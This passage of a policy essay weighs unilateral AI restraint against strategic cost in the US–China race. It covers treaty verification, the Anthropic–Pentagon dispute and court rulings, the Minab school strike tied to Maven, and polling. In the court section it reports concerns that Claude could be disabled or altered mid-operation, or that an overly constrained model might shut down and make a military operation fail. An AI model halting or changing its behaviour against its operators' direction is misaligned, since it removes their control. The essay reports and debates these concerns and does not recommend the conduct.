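Past breaches stayed hidden for years, while America leads China in AI by months. The Soviet germ-weapons programme took about 16 years to come to light, and Washington took about six to accuse Russia publicly over its cruise missile. In the simplest game-theory model, inspectors may deter cheating by catching only a little over a third of breaches, provided they catch them in time.

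Inspectors might detect a breach at a known data centre. If the meters worked and inspectors compared the readings with the declared work every few weeks, a forbidden ten-month run would stand out long before it finished. Refusing to let inspectors in would also be a warning, as it was when Russia stopped New START inspections. A secret site with 10,000 chips might escape notice for years, but without better algorithms it would take eight years to reach the highest ceiling. The worst case is a well-hidden site with around 100,000 chips, which could produce a model at that ceiling in less than a year, perhaps before anyone found the site.

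Discovering the other side's breach late would hurt China more than the United States. If the United States caught China cheating, it could let its own companies, which have several times as much computing power, resume development. It would probably regain the lead unless China's head start had already set off runaway self-improvement in AI. China could not catch up so easily after a secret American training run. China therefore has more to gain from strict inspection, but it has usually been more reluctant than the United States to let inspectors in.

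Either country could also leave without cheating. The treaty on missile defences allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Under an AI agreement with the same clause, a government could spend those months buying chips, hiring researchers and preparing a training run to start on the first legal day. The notice would warn the other country, but six months could be most of the lead that country was trying to protect.

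## Weighing moral restraint against strategic disadvantage

If a country's rival leaves an AI agreement, the country has to decide whether to keep holding back alone. The United States and China already face that decision, since neither has promised to slow down. Better inspection can't settle it, because each side can assume the other is racing.

Some people think restraint is too dangerous for a country whose rivals show none. Others think a country must observe certain limits whatever its enemy does. A more practical approach is to work out how much strategic disadvantage each kind of restraint would bring and accept the kinds that are worth it.

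### Restraint as a luxury

Alexander Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, and Nicholas Zamiska is one of its senior executives. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they argue that free countries survive through strength as well as ideals, and that strength now depends on software. They complain that America's best engineers build shopping and advertising apps, and that some refuse to work for the armed forces. In 2018, for example, protests by Google employees led the company to give up its work on Maven.

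Karp and Zamiska write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build military AI. In their view, an engineer who refuses to build a weapon therefore doesn't stop others from building it, and may only ensure that an authoritarian army has it and a democratic one doesn't. They also think a country can argue about whether to send troops to war, but owes the troops it sends the best equipment it can make, including software.

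This is a strong argument against refusing all military work, especially as the PLA is trying to buy AI for almost every part of warfare. It is weaker against narrower limits, because a country can build AI for its army and still rule out some uses. It also assumes that whatever a country gives up would have been useful. There is little sign, for example, that giving up germ weapons left the United States weaker, even though the Soviet Union secretly built them. Palantir also makes money when armies buy more software, which is a reason to check how much disadvantage a particular limit would cause.

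### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

An army must keep some of the laws of war even if its enemy breaks them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in wartime, requires each side to protect civilians even when the other side attacks them. China and Russia have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic rule against attacking civilians. Civilians keep this protection because they did not commit their army's crimes.

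Countries have often treated rules about weapons as bargains that end if the other side breaks them. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas, each reserved the right to use gas against a country that used it first.

A slowdown in frontier AI is more like the ban on gas. A commander who spares a hospital saves the people inside whatever the enemy does, but a country that slows its AI alone may save nobody if a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later. Slowing down would still make an accident in its own laboratories less likely, so the country still has a duty to be careful, but a weaker one if slowing alone does little good. Checking that a target picked by an AI system is military before firing is more like sparing the hospital, because it protects the people nearby immediately, regardless of what China does.

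The philosopher Michael Walzer defended limits of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which a country may attack civilians if the danger is imminent and defeat would be far worse than losing an ordinary war. Walzer thought Britain might have met both conditions after the fall of France in 1940, when it faced Nazi conquest and could strike back at Germany only with bombers. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when Walzer thought the exception no longer applied.

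Critics think the exception is too dangerous to allow. The philosopher Tony Coady objected that if states may kill innocent people to save themselves, armed groups that fear for their own people's survival can claim the same right. It is also hard to stop relying on the exception. In Walzer's own example, the British bombing grew heavier after its justification no longer applied.

Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent Chinese dominance might call the AI race a supreme emergency. That outcome may be bad enough to qualify, but it is hard to call the danger imminent while America is ahead. The race also differs from Britain's bombing in 1940, which killed people in the enemy's country. A careless race to superintelligence would endanger billions of people in countries that aren't racing, as well as the racing country's own citizens, whom the exception is supposed to save.

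### What different restraints cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety testing. He put the annual spending of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from extra staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1 percent.

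He also estimated that having ten times a rival's computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If a company with higher costs has to train a proportionally smaller model, this estimate can be used to convert those costs into a delay.

| Restraint by one country alone | Assumed burden | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, direct cost only | 0.1 percent of training costs | 4 to 8 hours |
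| Safety testing, including staff and complexity | 1 percent | 2 to 3 days |
| Testing, outside audits and chip tracking | 2 percent | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten measures that each add 10 percent | About 160 percent | 5 to 10 months |
| Waiting six weeks before a training run, twice a year | 12 weeks a year | Up to 12 weeks a year |
| A one-year pause | 12 months | Up to 12 months |

The fourth row covers the argument that small burdens add up. Alexander raised it himself, supposing that he had underestimated the cost tenfold and that ten such rules might follow. He answered that other policies matter far more. He cited a projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips freely could cut the advantage to about 2 times. He suspected that people who worry about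 losing to China because of safety tests, but not because of chip sales, are motivated by something other than China.

He also thought some safety rules could lengthen the American lead. A company that secures its data centres so that a dangerous model can't get out also makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal the model.

Alexander's argument is convincing for testing, but money is a poor measure of delay. If the American lead is six months, a six-week wait before the next training run, like Anthropic's, uses up a quarter of it, however little the tests cost. But a company that holds back a finished model while its researchers work on the next one loses sales but little progress. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also have to wait for the release.

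A long pause by America alone could therefore use up its whole lead, while ordinary testing would barely reduce it. A ban on one military use can't be measured by its effect on the lead, because it leaves the pace of research unchanged. The disadvantage depends on the war. Refusing to let drones choose their own targets would matter little in peacetime, but it could lose battles in which the enemy had jammed every radio link.

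### Weapons that fail

Holding back a weapon that doesn't work well can also make an army stronger. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that lowering safety standards to keep up with China may itself put the United States at a disadvantage, because an enemy could exploit flaws in hastily adopted systems. They note that people who invoke the Cold War to justify haste misread its history, because American engineers developed modern methods of measuring risk during the nuclear arms race, while the country was trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

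Their low opinion of AI's abilities is out of date, since models in 2026 can do much that those of early 2025 could not. But a more capable weapon still needs testing, because people trust it with more. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot was advanced and heavily automated, and it worked well enough for its crews to rely on it.

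Waiting for perfect reliability also has disadvantages. Ukraine uses drones even though they often miss, because they are cheap and an operator can launch another. How reliable a weapon needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. An army can accept many misses from a drone over an empty trench, but very few mistakes from a system that classifies buildings as barracks or schools.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

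The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was partly about reliability. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

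Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different kinds of reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

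Anthropic's restriction on weapons therefore depended on how much strategic disadvantage it would cause, and the company could lift it once the models were good enough. The restriction on surveillance would stay in place regardless of how good the models became or what China did.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, barring it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats together implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

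Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required. He also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. The memo also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports identified this as the January raid that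 captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The best defence of the government's position came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump. In a brief to the appeals court, it argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk in battle even if it means no harm. This is a serious point, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It explains why the Pentagon might choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but is a much weaker reason for making a company that sells the army only lorry tyres stop using Claude.

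### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. So far, Anthropic has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description.

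The evidence before her undermined much of Michael's memo. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter it or shut it down once it was running on military systems. The two restrictions were only contract terms. The government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a threat to national security, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

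In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the government's exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against a court's interference, during a war, in how the Pentagon obtains AI. On 25 September, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018.

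Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government didn't have to show any bad motive. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

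Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

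Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were wise or would have put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Michael did not name any operation in his memo that the limits had prevented. The clearest military loss came from the government's response, since the Pentagon gave up a model that its secretary had praised. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos.

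Because OpenAI took the contract, the Pentagon did not have to give up autonomous weapons. Companies that want to set similar limits now know they could lose government business. A limit that binds all of them would have to come from Congress.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That morning two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

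The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March, but it had not released the findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. What the public knows about the causes comes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. They described several failures:

- Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility.
- Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military database.
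- The Pentagon had cut staff, including in the office that works to protect civilians.
- Some officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag information that was out of date.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. China Central Television included this reply when it relayed the American reports to Chinese audiences in September.

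AI's exact part in the strike is less certain than the headline on Erfan's article implies. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the findings of an inquiry. Nobody has shown that the software malfunctioned, and it may have worked as designed with a record that was years out of date. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

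If Petraeus is right, the strike would have satisfied a rule that required only a human decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua described this weakness when he warned that human oversight can become a formality. Someone had to notice that the record was old, and officers who expected the software to flag it had less reason to check.

A better check would have slowed the attack, though perhaps not by much. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If an analyst had spent two hours comparing each one with recent images, the work would have taken 250 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot to do in one day, but planners could have checked fixed sites, such as schools, in the weeks before the war. Mobile missile launchers are harder because they may move or fire before an analyst finishes.

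### What the public would accept

Elected governments also have to consider whether voters would support holding back alone. Political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but the pollsters had given respondents no context.

In two survey experiments, Horowitz gave groups of Americans different scenarios to read. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops. Many who opposed autonomous weapons in the abstract apparently did so only as long as nobody else had them.

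Newer polls about AI in general seem to point the other way. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked American voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound like a way of competing with China. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

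These two polls did not specify whether China would slow down too, so they can't show how much people's answers depend on that. They are compatible with Horowitz's results if people distinguish between kinds of restraint much as Alexander does. Voters may accept safety rules that they expect to have few drawbacks, whatever China does, and still refuse to give up a weapon that China has. A pollster could measure the effect of China's participation by describing the same one-year slowdown to two groups and telling only one of them that China had agreed to it.

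### Racing for democracy's sake

Many people who want America to race say they are defending democracy. Karp and Zamiska make this argument, and Amodei wrote in his February statement of using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries" even as he refused the Pentagon. The strongest version of this argument is that a country that loses its freedom to a foreign power may never regain it, whereas voters can correct most mistakes their own government makes in a hurry.

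Khlaaf and West think such a race can damage what it is supposed to protect. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr argued that autocratic governments and armies mostly ask whether a risk threatens the state or society as a whole, while democracies also consider what happens to each person. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept. By that standard, a government that lets AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable because China is close behind has begun to judge risk as its rival does.

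Starr's rule also counts against Anthropic, since a company's executives decided which military uses were too dangerous. AFPI used much the same principle to defend the Pentagon. But the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses is democratic only to the extent that the law is up to date, and Congress has not yet decided how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Until it does, either a company or a cabinet secretary will make a choice that Starr would leave to elected lawmakers.

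Drexel wants America to compete hard but doubts that winning alone would protect American values. He points out that American engineers designed the internet to be open, but China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship with help from American companies. He also thinks American AI may be weakening democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation. He wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should look like.

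Democracies have given up freedoms in an emergency and later recovered them. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Defeating Germany and Japan was still worth a great deal to democracy, so a government can do serious wrong in a contest it is right to win. But the camps did nothing to help win the war, and Congress did not apologise or pay compensation until 1988.

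Some of the limits now in dispute would also put America at little disadvantage. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not stop the armed forces from using any missile, drone or cyber tool against China. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence work, and Amodei supported lawful counterintelligence, so the government could still have looked for Chinese spies. China's refusal to show restraint is therefore a poor reason to drop that limit. It is a better reason to reconsider a ban on autonomous weapons, because that ban might one day lead to the deaths of American soldiers.
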